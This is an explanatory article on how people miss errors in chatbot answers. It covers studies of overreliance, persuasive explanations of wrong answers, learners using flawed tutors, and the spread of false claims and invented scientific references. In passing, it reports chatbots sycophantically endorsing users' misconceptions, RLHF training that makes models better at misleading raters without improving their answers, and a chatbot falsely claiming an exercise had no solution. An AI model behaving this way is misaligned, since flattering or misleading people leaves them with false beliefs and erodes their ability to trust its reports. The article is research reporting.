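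A larger study compared how careful and careless users behave. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) logged people's actions while they used a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation, and measured how much of that misinformation ended up in their finished work. The 77 participants answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026).

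People who absorbed little of the misinformation tended to read the task instructions carefully at the start, and to work more independently once they had checked the chatbot's response. Those who absorbed a lot often skipped that first reading, pasted in whole paragraphs and kept going back to the chatbot's text. Some of them hesitated over a false statement, so they had at least begun to doubt it, but they accepted it anyway. This pattern doesn't show that reading the instructions protects anyone, because more motivated people might both read the instructions and notice errors.

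### Explanations that support wrong answers

A reader who doubts an answer can quickly ask the chatbot to justify it, but the justification is often convincing even when the answer is wrong.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared this with reading the source. They used a language model to extract five answers from each of three articles about threatened animals, such as the study's location and main finding, and to write plausible wrong versions of those answers. One article, about a Scottish bird called the capercaillie, reports that feeding its predators cut attacks on nests from 53 to 22 percent. The wrong version gave a 35 percent rise in breeding success and a 70 percent drop in predator sightings.

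Each of 162 people then judged 15 answers, of which 70 percent were correct on average. A third of the people had the full article, a third had the three paragraphs that a search program found to best match the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer. The table below shows the results, and its last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
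|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

People who read the explanations accepted about 60 percent of the wrong answers, more than twice as many as people with the full article. The explanations nearly halved the time people took, and the shares of correct decisions were close enough that the differences could be due to chance. Someone who looked only at those two measures would recommend the explanations.

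To see where that figure comes from, let *x* be the share of correct answers that people accept and *y* the share of wrong answers they accept. Then

answers accepted = 0.7*x* + 0.3*y*

correct decisions = 0.7*x* + 0.3(1 − *y*)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *x* and leaves 0.6*y* − 0.3. For the explanations, the difference is 86.5 − 80.8 = 5.7 percentage points, so *y* = 0.357/0.6, or about 60 percent.

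The overall score doesn't show this difference because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. If 30 out of 100 answers were wrong, people with explanations would accept about 18 wrong answers and reject one correct answer, while people with passages would accept six wrong answers and reject 11 correct ones. The totals are similar, at 19 and 17 mistakes, but rejecting a correct answer usually leads only to some extra checking, whereas an accepted error stays in the text.

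The score becomes more misleading as errors get rarer. If only 10 percent of the answers were wrong and people's rates of accepting right and wrong answers stayed the same, readers of explanations would make the right decision 92 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the full article and 84 percent for passages. Explanations would score highest even though their readers still missed most of the errors.

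People's own impressions wouldn't have revealed the problem. All three groups were about equally confident in their decisions, at just over 4 out of 5. People who read explanations rated their trust in the AI that had produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people who had the full article.

The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as where a study took place, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than those with explanations. Irons and colleagues suggest that when an AI's answer is hard to check, people may accept it to avoid the effort.

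The experiment made errors harder for readers to catch in two ways. The researchers told readers that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had told the model to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. People with an explanation also couldn't open the article, so even a suspicious reader had nothing to compare it with. A chatbot that tried to find errors and linked to its sources would probably have misled fewer people.

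An older experiment deals with part of this objection. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify, half of which were true. Some participants saw only the claim, and others also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation from GPT-3.5, or both. The model had the same paragraphs and was asked whether the claim was true, so it wasn't told to defend a wrong answer. It answered correctly about 78 percent of the time.

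| What people saw | All claims | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | – | 87% | 43% |

Again, people scored almost the same overall whether they read passages or explanations, and explanations took them about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the model was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

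Having the passages as well didn't solve the problem. People who had both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages, and most said they had based their decision on them. When the model was wrong, they were still right only 43 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for people with passages alone. With 16 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. The gap between 43 and 35 percent could be too, so the experiment can't rule out some benefit from the passages.

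Participants who trusted a wrong explanation often said it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations also made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

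Developers may unintentionally make this worse. They commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answers they preferred more likely. If the raters miss an error, the training rewards it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that people accepted more of the models' wrong answers after this training, although the models hadn't become better at the tasks.

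Irons and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, so the pattern is not limited to GPT-3.5. It is harder to say whether the pattern is as strong with the best models of late 2026. Those models are wrong less often, so their explanations would mislead people less often. But their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, and readers who have seen many good explanations have less reason to doubt the next one.

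### Errors that readers do catch

Readers can still catch errors. In the 2026 experiment, members of the public who were given retrieved passages rejected about 81 percent of the wrong answers, spending about half a minute on each decision. They knew that their job was to find errors, errors were common, and the evidence was in front of them. They would probably have done worse if any of those conditions had been missing.

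Readers can sometimes spot an error from the text alone. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, when participants had only the explanation and correctly rejected it, their most common reason, in about 41 percent of cases, was that it contradicted itself. One claim, deliberately worded oddly, was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled this false, but its explanation had Hughes dying in Osterville, Massachusetts, and being buried in the Bronx. One participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

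This takes careful reading and no outside knowledge, but it catches only errors that create a contradiction, which the false ambulance fee did not. Feigh cites a study in which seeing an AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones, where they needed the help most. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) describes a similar argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely make people and AI more accurate together because the explanations seldom help anyone verify the answer.

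Clinicians are much better at catching errors in notes that software has transcribed from speech. *For the record*, a review of such systems, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Omissions may be especially hard to find, according to the review, but the physicians who checked messages to patients caught them about as often as other errors.

Those physicians did much worse, missing most of the planted errors. The tasks differ in too many ways to be sure why, but a likely reason is that doctors who dictate a note remember what they said, and a misheard word often looks odd. A chatbot's mistake about an unfamiliar subject usually looks like the rest of the answer, and the reader has no memory of the right version to compare it with.

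## Learning an unfamiliar subject from generated explanations

Beginners have the most use for explanations but are the least able to check them. They lack the knowledge that would expose a mistake, which is usually why they asked for an explanation. The physicians who missed errors in AI-drafted messages did so despite knowing medicine.

*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review of research on teaching programming with AI, notes that fluent text can be most persuasive when the learner knows too little to challenge it. It cites a study in which stronger novices could ignore an AI's poor suggestions, but those suggestions could mislead struggling students further.

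### What beginners can't see

An expert often notices a surprising claim before checking anything. Someone who has lived in Japan, for example, would question a claim that ambulances there normally charge a fee. Every claim is equally new to a beginner, so they can't focus their checking on the doubtful ones.

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they recognise false answers. Of the 96 usable comments, 46 percent described checking the answer, for example by comparing it with lecture slides or running the code. The rest described impressions, such as noticing "when it talks nonsense" or finding the answer illogical or too long.

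The students mostly reported errors in programming and other technical subjects, and often mentioned invented references. Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that these are the errors students can detect, not necessarily the most common ones. A computer engineering student can run a faulty program and watch it fail, but has no similar test for an account of medieval land law. Surveys of students also miss errors that the students didn't notice. In *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (2026), 84 percent of respondents said they had received incorrect or confusing answers.

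Beginners also have trouble judging sources. One of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students asked for a journal paper and got a PDF that students had shared. This student noticed, but someone who had never read a journal article might not have.

Missing information is even harder to notice. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams. In six cases, the feedback treated Pearson's and Spearman's correlations alike, leaving out that Spearman's also works for ordinal data, such as ratings from "poor" to "excellent", which have an order but no fixed distance between them. The paper contrasts convincing errors like this with obvious ones, such as feedback that added birds and fish to a question about dogs and cats.

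### How one false definition spreads through a subject

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely a set of points follows a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman's replaces each value with its rank first, so it measures only how consistently one quantity rises or falls as the other rises. Suppose a chatbot tells a beginner that Spearman's coefficient measures closeness to a straight line. The beginner then reads that a culture of bacteria grew from 1,000 to 16,000 cells in four hours, and that Spearman's coefficient between time and the number of cells was 1. They might reason as follows:

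1. A coefficient of 1 is the maximum, so the counts lie exactly on a rising straight line.
2. On a straight line, growth is the same every hour. The culture gained 15,000 cells in four hours, or 3,750 per hour.
3. After eight hours it will have 1,000 + 8 × 3,750 = 31,000 cells.

Every step follows from the definition, and the arithmetic is right. But if the bacteria doubled every hour, the Spearman coefficient would also be 1, because each count would be higher than the one before.

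| Hours | Cells if they double every hour | Cells on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 8,500 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 12,250 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 8 | 256,000 | 31,000 |

If the doubling continues, the forecast for eight hours is too low by a factor of more than eight. Rechecking the calculation won't reveal this. In a long explanation, the definition may also appear several pages before the forecast, and a beginner may not realise that the forecast depends on it. Even a beginner who discovers that the forecast is wrong may correct the number and keep the definition.

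### Studies with planted errors

To measure how often learners catch errors, Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built an introductory statistics chatbot with specific factual errors planted in its answers about the topics people were studying. The 177 participants had an online textbook, search engines, and a button under every answer for reporting problems, and they could earn a small bonus for using the button.

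People learning from a chatbot had only about a 15 percent chance of correctly reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent for those who used a chatbot without errors. Some people may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the practice scores suggest that most didn't notice.

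Learners who knew less about statistics beforehand had larger drops, as did women. Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which rarely helps someone who knows little about the subject or misunderstands it. Participants who trusted the chatbot less caught more of its errors. Non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience reported fewer errors.

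Non-native speakers may also receive worse answers. According to MIT's *AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*, three older models answered less accurately when the question came with a short biography describing the user as a non-native speaker or as having less formal education.

Li and colleagues call their design quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap in scores. The practice problems also covered the topics of the planted errors. A chatbot that made only occasional mistakes would lower a learner's overall score much less, though it might lower their score just as much on the topic it got wrong.

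In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, a randomised study, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners twelve maths problems. Some learners received accurate AI feedback, some received feedback that was wrong half the time or every time, and some received none. Those whose feedback was always wrong still improved, and by significantly more than those without feedback. They were also more confused and spent longer on the problems. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result.

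This is good evidence that wrong feedback doesn't always prevent learning, but it probably doesn't apply to ordinary chatbot use. Learners soon discover that a tutor is unreliable if it is wrong every time, but not if it is usually right. The abstract reports no significant gain for the group whose feedback was wrong half the time, but this doesn't show that they learned less than the others. In school maths, learners can also often check feedback with a calculation. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback, but the effect of the feedback on learning did not differ significantly with prior knowledge.

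Students who have taken a course can be very good at catching errors in generated solutions. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students GPT-5.1's solutions to four multiple-choice physics problems. Two solutions were right and two were wrong. All the students had taken or were taking a relevant course. They accepted only 7.9 percent of the wrong solutions, but also rejected 21.1 percent of the correct ones.

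The students' success must be partly due to the set-up, since their only task was to judge the solutions, half of which were wrong. If a more accurate model got only 5 of 100 solutions wrong and the students' error rates stayed the same, they would reject four or five of the wrong solutions and about 20 of the correct ones. A beginner who investigated every rejection would spend most of that time on correct material, and might well stop investigating.

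Sometimes the error is the learner's own, and the chatbot agrees with it. Bo (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave novices a complex problem and one of two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. People relied on unhelpful answers in 47 percent of their interactions with the agreeable chatbot, but rarely with the other. Seventy-one percent didn't notice the chatbots' sycophancy, and people rated both equally helpful and reliable. A beginner who asks a chatbot to confirm their understanding may therefore learn little from its agreement.

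In everyday study, misunderstanding a correct answer may be a bigger problem than believing a wrong one. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for quizzes. In 66 of them, students followed correct advice and still got the answer wrong. In 13, they followed incorrect advice and got the answer wrong, and in nine, they ignored incorrect advice and answered correctly.

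### Studies of effort and memory

People can also learn less from a chatbot than from web search even when the chatbot makes no mistakes. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven experiments with 10,462 people. Those who learned about a topic from a model's summary risked developing shallower knowledge than those who used ordinary web search, even when the results contained the same core facts. Melumad and Yun attribute this to the summary sparing people the work of finding sources and putting them together.

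The participants then wrote advice for somebody else. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators who didn't know where the advice came from found the advice based on model summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy. The participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, PsyPost notes, so people with a stake in the subject might make more effort.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is a study of mathematics practice. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. The public broadcaster KQED reports that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48 percent more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17 percent worse on a later test taken on their own. It also reports that a version that gave hints and withheld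 answers raised practice performance by 127 percent, and that its users did as well on the test as students who had practised without AI.

These experiments measured effort and retention, not how many false beliefs people acquired. A student can fail a test question because they let the chatbot do the practice or because they learned a wrong rule from it, and the cause can't be identified from the score alone. A chatbot that makes no errors would fix only the second problem.

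### Trials in which AI helped

*AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* reports that in a trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025), undergraduates learned more physics in less time from an AI tutor than in an active-learning class, and felt more engaged and motivated. This was a demanding comparison, because the class was designed to make students work through problems instead of listening to a lecture. But the instructors had given the tutor step-by-step solutions, so its explanations were less likely to contain errors than an ordinary chatbot's.

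In newer trials, researchers often prepare the material too. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), people practised writing equations for described scenarios with a tutor based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tutor had the correct equation and a pre-written explanation. If someone hadn't found the equation after six replies, the tutor stated and explained it. No human reviewed or edited the tutor's messages, so the prepared material was the main safeguard against errors.

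A teacher can also check explanations before students see them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors reviewed every message drafted by the AI tutor LearnLM. They found factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts, about 0.1 percent. One draft gave 2 instead of 3 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor corrected it before sending. The error rate is low, but the messages were short and about school maths, and someone studying alone has no tutor to catch the errors that do occur.

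The most relevant trial for independent learners used ordinary ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay. Half the students could use AI. That group scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on an unaided test right afterwards. A week later the difference was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), which could be due to chance.

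These gains are modest in absolute terms, a little over a third of a question on each test. Cheating may explain part of the gain on the first test, because more students in the AI group broke the rules during it. Excluding the students who admitted cheating reduces that gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later. The overall result is in line with 14 other trials, which had an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations.

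Contractor and Reyes also had the essays graded for accuracy, which comes closer to measuring false belief than a test score does. A week later, the AI group's unaided essays scored slightly higher, though again this could be chance. So these students showed no sign of having picked up more errors than the others. The graders were a language model and people with advanced degrees, though not necessarily in the subject, so they may have missed some errors.

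The results also varied with how students used the chatbot. Most used it to explain things, and a week later they still scored somewhat higher than students without AI. The 9 percent who used it only to do the work for them got much better marks for their first essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. Students chose how to use it, so this comparison is only suggestive. Outside the laboratory, students also choose how long to study, and Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that widespread AI use would raise learning overall.

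*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) measured false beliefs directly, in an experiment where people talked to a chatbot about the financial misconception they held most strongly. Their belief in it fell by about 30 points more than their belief in neutral statements, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the change persisted ten days later. But the researchers knew which beliefs were false and could aim the chatbot at them, whereas a beginner usually can't tell a chatbot which of their beliefs to correct.

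### Compared with what?

Whether a beginner should learn from a chatbot depends on what they would do otherwise. Steinbach and colleagues found that accurate AI feedback is clearly better than no explanation. People teaching themselves an obscure subject may often have no other explanation available, but models also make more mistakes on obscure subjects.

A search page makes the learner do more work, and Melumad and Yun's results suggest that the work is useful. It also shows several sources side by side, so a beginner who would not have doubted a single answer can see that the sources disagree. But the beginner then has to decide which source to believe, and some of the pages may be unchecked AI text.

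For an established subject such as introductory statistics, few sources are more reliable than a good textbook. Somebody who knows the subject has chosen what to include, put the ideas in order and written exercises with answers. But a textbook can't explain a step again in different words, and a recent topic may not have one.

A learner can use a chatbot alongside a textbook and web search. Every student in Contractor and Reyes's trial had an introductory text and could search the web, so their result supports adding a chatbot to those sources, not replacing them. But the statistics learners in the study by Li and colleagues also had a textbook and a search engine, and they still missed most of the errors. A reliable source helps only if the learner compares the chatbot's answers with it.

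### Checks that a beginner can afford

A beginner can't spend three minutes checking each of 60 claims, but can test what they have learned on a problem with a known answer. If they learned a wrong method from the chatbot, they will often get a wrong result, even if they can't tell why. The test takes little time when a textbook or course supplies the problems.

The check fails when the wrong idea gives the right answer. Suppose the beginner who misunderstood Spearman's coefficient practises on counts of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. These lie on a straight line, so the coefficient is 1 under either definition and the exercise seems to confirm the mistake. Data that rise along a curve would expose it, but a beginner doesn't know to look for them. A textbook author who knows the common mistakes can choose exercises that reveal them, which is a good reason not to let the chatbot write all the exercises.

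A chatbot's errors can also make a learner doubt the exercise itself. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student who asked GPT-3.5 to help correct faulty code. After several failed attempts, the chatbot claimed that the code had no faults and the exercise had no solution. Today's models would probably solve that exercise, but a student would face the same difficulty with any problem the model couldn't solve.

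In some subjects, a learner can test a prediction instead. In the bacteria example, the false definition implies about 8,500 cells after two hours. From a single count of 4,000, the learner would know something was wrong, but not whether the error was in the definition, the arithmetic or the count. In many subjects, such as history and law, a beginner can test few predictions at home, and nobody should test a claim about drug doses this way.

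A learner can check an explanation in any subject by reading one cited source closely. It is probably best to check an early definition, because a mistake there affects everything after it. A few minutes with a statistics textbook would have corrected the definition of Spearman's coefficient and saved the learner from the false forecast. But reading one source leaves the other claims unchecked, and the source itself can be wrong or out of date. A learner who reads only the cited passage also won't find out what the chatbot left out.

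Some of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students checked answers with even less effort, by asking the same question again and seeing whether the answer changed. This can work when a model's wrong answers vary from one attempt to the next. KQED described a 2024 test in which researchers asked ChatGPT each question ten times and took the most common answer. The error rate fell to between 0 and 2 percent in algebra, but only from 29 to 13 percent in statistics. Repetition can't remove an error that the model makes consistently. Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 mechanics questions, each a hundred times, and on two of them it chose the same wrong answer every time.

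A check is also useful only if learners do it. Students interviewed for *Relying on LLMs* (2026) said they tried to understand a chatbot's quiz answers when they had time, partly because the answers could be wrong. Close to a deadline, four of them copied the answers and never looked at them again.

Teaching people to check has had mixed results. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues gave high-school students a two-and-a-half-hour lesson on hallucinations and recorded how 19 of them worked before and after. The students took many more precautions when answering questions about current events, but hardly changed how they looked for citations. Before the lesson, all of them had said they knew chatbots could be wrong.

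Changing the chatbot can also help. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), by the team behind the statistics experiment, found that shorter answers helped learners detect logical errors but didn't get them to consult other sources more. Expressing uncertainty in every answer doesn't show learners which answers to check, but it led them to adopt fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers, with mixed effects on how much they learned.

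Tiffany Li, who led both studies, suggests that teachers might withhold chatbots until students have learned the basics, then let them use one to prepare for a test. By then the students would have some knowledge to check the answers against. This is workable in a course, where a teacher can decide when the class is ready. People learning on their own would first have to learn the basics elsewhere, but many of them turn to a chatbot because they want the basics.

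## How a false statement spreads after publication

A learner who believes a false definition mostly harms their own work. If they post it on a public web page, other people can find it through a search engine, copy it and cite it, and a developer can train a later language model on it.

A language model falsely wrote that there is normally a fee for calling an ambulance in Japan. A travel blogger could then include the claim in a guide to emergencies abroad. The example is hypothetical from the blogger onward, but other claims have spread in similar ways.

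### Publication

The claim is easiest to stop before the blogger posts it, while there is only one copy. But checking the whole answer could take the blogger half an hour, and most of the benefit would go to readers.

Newspapers have more to lose and employ editors to catch mistakes, but they miss some too. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) lists dozens of cases in the British trade publication Press Gazette. The one closest to explanatory text is a fact box in the Danish newspaper Politiken that got some of an author's books and prizes wrong. Politiken has a tool that builds fact boxes from its own archive, but somebody used an open AI tool instead and nobody checked the result.

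In spring 2026 The New York Times quoted the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre as calling on "turncoats" who switch parties to resign their seats. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. Poilievre did want voters to be able to petition to remove such politicians, so an editor who knew his position had little reason to doubt the quote. The reporter could have caught the error by searching the speech for the quoted words. The newspaper published a correction more than two weeks later.

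The person quoted is well placed to catch an invented quote, because they know what they said. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, published fabricated quotes in 15 of 53 blog posts after relying on AI summaries of reports. Columbia Journalism Review published an account by one of the people he misquoted. Vandermeersch had noticed AI-generated quotes in two articles in late 2025 but had not corrected them.

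Tobitt's list can include only mistakes that somebody noticed, so it probably overrepresents false quotes and fake authors compared with wrong facts about subjects that no reader knew well. For example, nobody at a Japanese fire department is likely to read an English travel blog and notice a mistake about the department.

### Copying

A second travel site now rewrites the blogger's guide, and a third rewrites the second. Either site could stop the claim from spreading further by looking for a Japanese source, but checking seems less necessary once someone has published it. The Canadian magazine Policy Options accepted an article by Daniel Robson, apparently an AI-generated persona, partly because other Canadian outlets had already run his work. Its editor told Tobitt this was "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential".

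In May 2026 at least eight news outlets, including The Telegraph, the Mirror and the New York Post, ran a picture of Thai policemen who had supposedly dressed in drag to catch a drug dealer. The picture and the story both came from one police station's Facebook page, and somebody had used AI to add the clothes. The outlets had some reason to trust the page, since a police station is normally a good source on its own arrests. But a reader who saw the picture in three newspapers was still relying on that one page.

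Corrections often don't reach the copies. The Port St Joe Star in Florida took down an opinion column after OpenAI traced it to a covert influence operation, but what appears to be the same column was still online at another Florida newspaper in October. An honest mistake can survive in the same way. If the travel blogger corrects the guide, the people who run the two sites that rewrote it will probably never find out.

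### Citation and false confirmation

A journalist writing about travel insurance finds all three websites. If the sites had worked independently and each had a 10 percent chance of being wrong about the fee, all three would be wrong only 0.1 percent of the time. If two of them copied the first, all three would be wrong 10 percent of the time. To find out whether the sites copied each other, the journalist has to trace each page to its source, and travel guides often don't name one.

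Wikipedia has long had a version of this problem. Somebody adds a claim without a source, a journalist repeats it without mentioning Wikipedia, and an editor then cites the journalist's article as the source. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this pattern "citogenesis" in 2011. In 2008, the student Dylan Breves made up the name "Brazilian aardvark" as a joke and added it to the entry on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Eric Randall reported in The New Yorker in 2014 that British newspapers and a university press book had since used the name, and that Wikipedia cited a 2010 article in The Telegraph for it. Unlike a claim about an ambulance fee, a nickname can become true if enough people use it.

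Wikipedia keeps a dated record of every edit, so a checker can see whether a claim was already there before the article cited to support it. Chatbot answers usually leave no public record. Some errors also recur every time a model is asked the same question, as GPT-5.1's did on two of Deutsch and Oca's mechanics questions, so two writers who ask the same model separately can get the same false claim. They would then seem to confirm each other, and comparing dates wouldn't reveal the common source because neither copied the other.

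### Invented references in science

Fabricated references appear in scientific papers even though authors list their sources and reviewers usually read a paper before a journal publishes it. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers for references to works that don't exist and found 4,046 in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one such reference in 2023. The rate was one in 458 in 2025 and had reached one in 277 by early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

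Some authors and paper mills (businesses that sell research papers) also invent references, so language models are not the only possible cause. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the detection system had a precision of 91 percent, so about one in eleven flagged references was presumably not invented.

A second audit found much higher numbers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz also used. They tracked the share of references that matched no database entry, without deciding which individual references were invented. Typing errors and obscure sources always leave some references unmatched, but that share was stable until late 2022. They attributed the rise since then to language models, and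 estimated that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27 percent of PubMed Central references in August 2025 were invented. Topaz's figures for late 2025 work out to about 0.013 percent, roughly a twentieth of that. Topaz's count misses invented references that the system couldn't confirm. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues includes any other kind of mismatch that became more common after 2022. However, they consider it a lower bound, and they found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance. The true rate may lie between the two, but both audits show a steep rise beginning around mid-2024.

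The measured rate of phantom citations can depend heavily on the method used to check them. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own first version, which had reported that 17 percent of references in a set of AI survey papers were phantom citations. A new audit that used the reference lists in the source files found a rate of about 0.14 percent. Most of the references wrongly counted as invented came from errors in extraction and classification.

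Audits of single fields are small enough for people to confirm each case. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed that 30 of 464 suspicious references in computing education papers were invented. At SIGCSE TS, the largest conference in the sample, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers were from the most recent conference.

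Existing safeguards stop few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent pass moderation at the preprint server arXiv, which doesn't systematically check reference lists. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained unmatched references, and 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there. If both rates applied to the same paper, about two thirds of its invented references would remain after moderation and publication.

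Invented references also look plausible. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* found that they recombine parts of real references, and Zhao and colleagues found that the real researchers named in them tend to be prolific. Occasionally the supposed author notices. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill describe how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received a Google Scholar notification that a dental journal had cited his work. He didn't recognise the reference, but its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

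After publication, an invented reference can make the work it cites seem real. Google Scholar can create an entry for a work because papers cite it, even if it has no copy of the work. An author who looks up a doubtful reference may find such an entry and stop checking. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. Their method accepts a reference if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, so it would miss an invented reference that enough authors had copied. According to HealthDay, Topaz says some of the fake references in the biomedical audit already appear in other papers.

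Finding the errors has led to few corrections so far. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of the flagged papers remained uncorrected.

An invented reference doesn't make the sentence it supports false, and one bad entry in a long list may do little harm. An invented study with invented data does more damage. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* explains that such a study can pass through a meta-analysis into advice to doctors. A meta-analysis needs a study's numbers, so if a reference is to a work that doesn't exist, its authors should discover this when they try to get the data. The counts are still useful evidence about checking in general, because looking up a title is among the quickest checks there are, and thousands of papers got through without anyone doing it successfully.

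### Search engines and chatbots

A traveller now asks a chatbot about ambulances in Japan, and the chatbot searches the web and finds the three travel sites. It would avoid the error if it prioritised a Japanese ministry's website, but it may not find the right page, especially when few reliable English-language sources cover the subject.

Grokipedia is an example of how generated text can reach people through other companies' chatbots. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes an analysis of Grokipedia's sources by Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech. Of its roughly 43 million citations, about 2.6 million, or 6 percent, go to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. The 34 citations to the conspiracy site InfoWars and 42 to the white nationalist forum Stormfront are a negligible share of the total. The 6 percent isn't an error rate, since an unreliable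 source can be right on a particular point, and some conservatives consider Wikipedia's list biased.

Dataconomy reports that The Guardian asked GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions and found nine citations of Grokipedia in the answers. The model cited Grokipedia on more obscure subjects, including for claims about the historian Richard Evans that The Guardian had already debunked, but not on subjects where the press had widely reported Grokipedia's mistakes, such as the HIV/AIDS epidemic.

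Grokipedia is still a small source overall. The marketing firm Profound estimated early on that it made up 0.01 to 0.02 percent of ChatGPT's daily citations, according to Storyboard18. Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* found that Wikipedia had 1,615 times as much traffic but only 70 times as many citations from AI tools. Relative to traffic, AI tools therefore cite Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia, and its claims reach people who never visit the site.

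A search company can reduce a source's reach fairly quickly. According to the marketing company Stan Ventures, estimated mentions of Grokipedia in Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries above search results) fell from 1,000 a day in January 2026 to 132 in April. ChatGPT's citations of Grokipedia didn't follow the same pattern.

AI tools can repeat a false claim even after fact-checkers have published a correction. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about false claims and fake content circulating online, and got misinformation both before and after it published its own articles on them. It also ran stills from misleading videos through Google Lens, an image search tool. The Northern Times reports that the AI summaries failed on at least ten clips, and in four cases repeated claims that Full Fact had already debunked.

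### Training data

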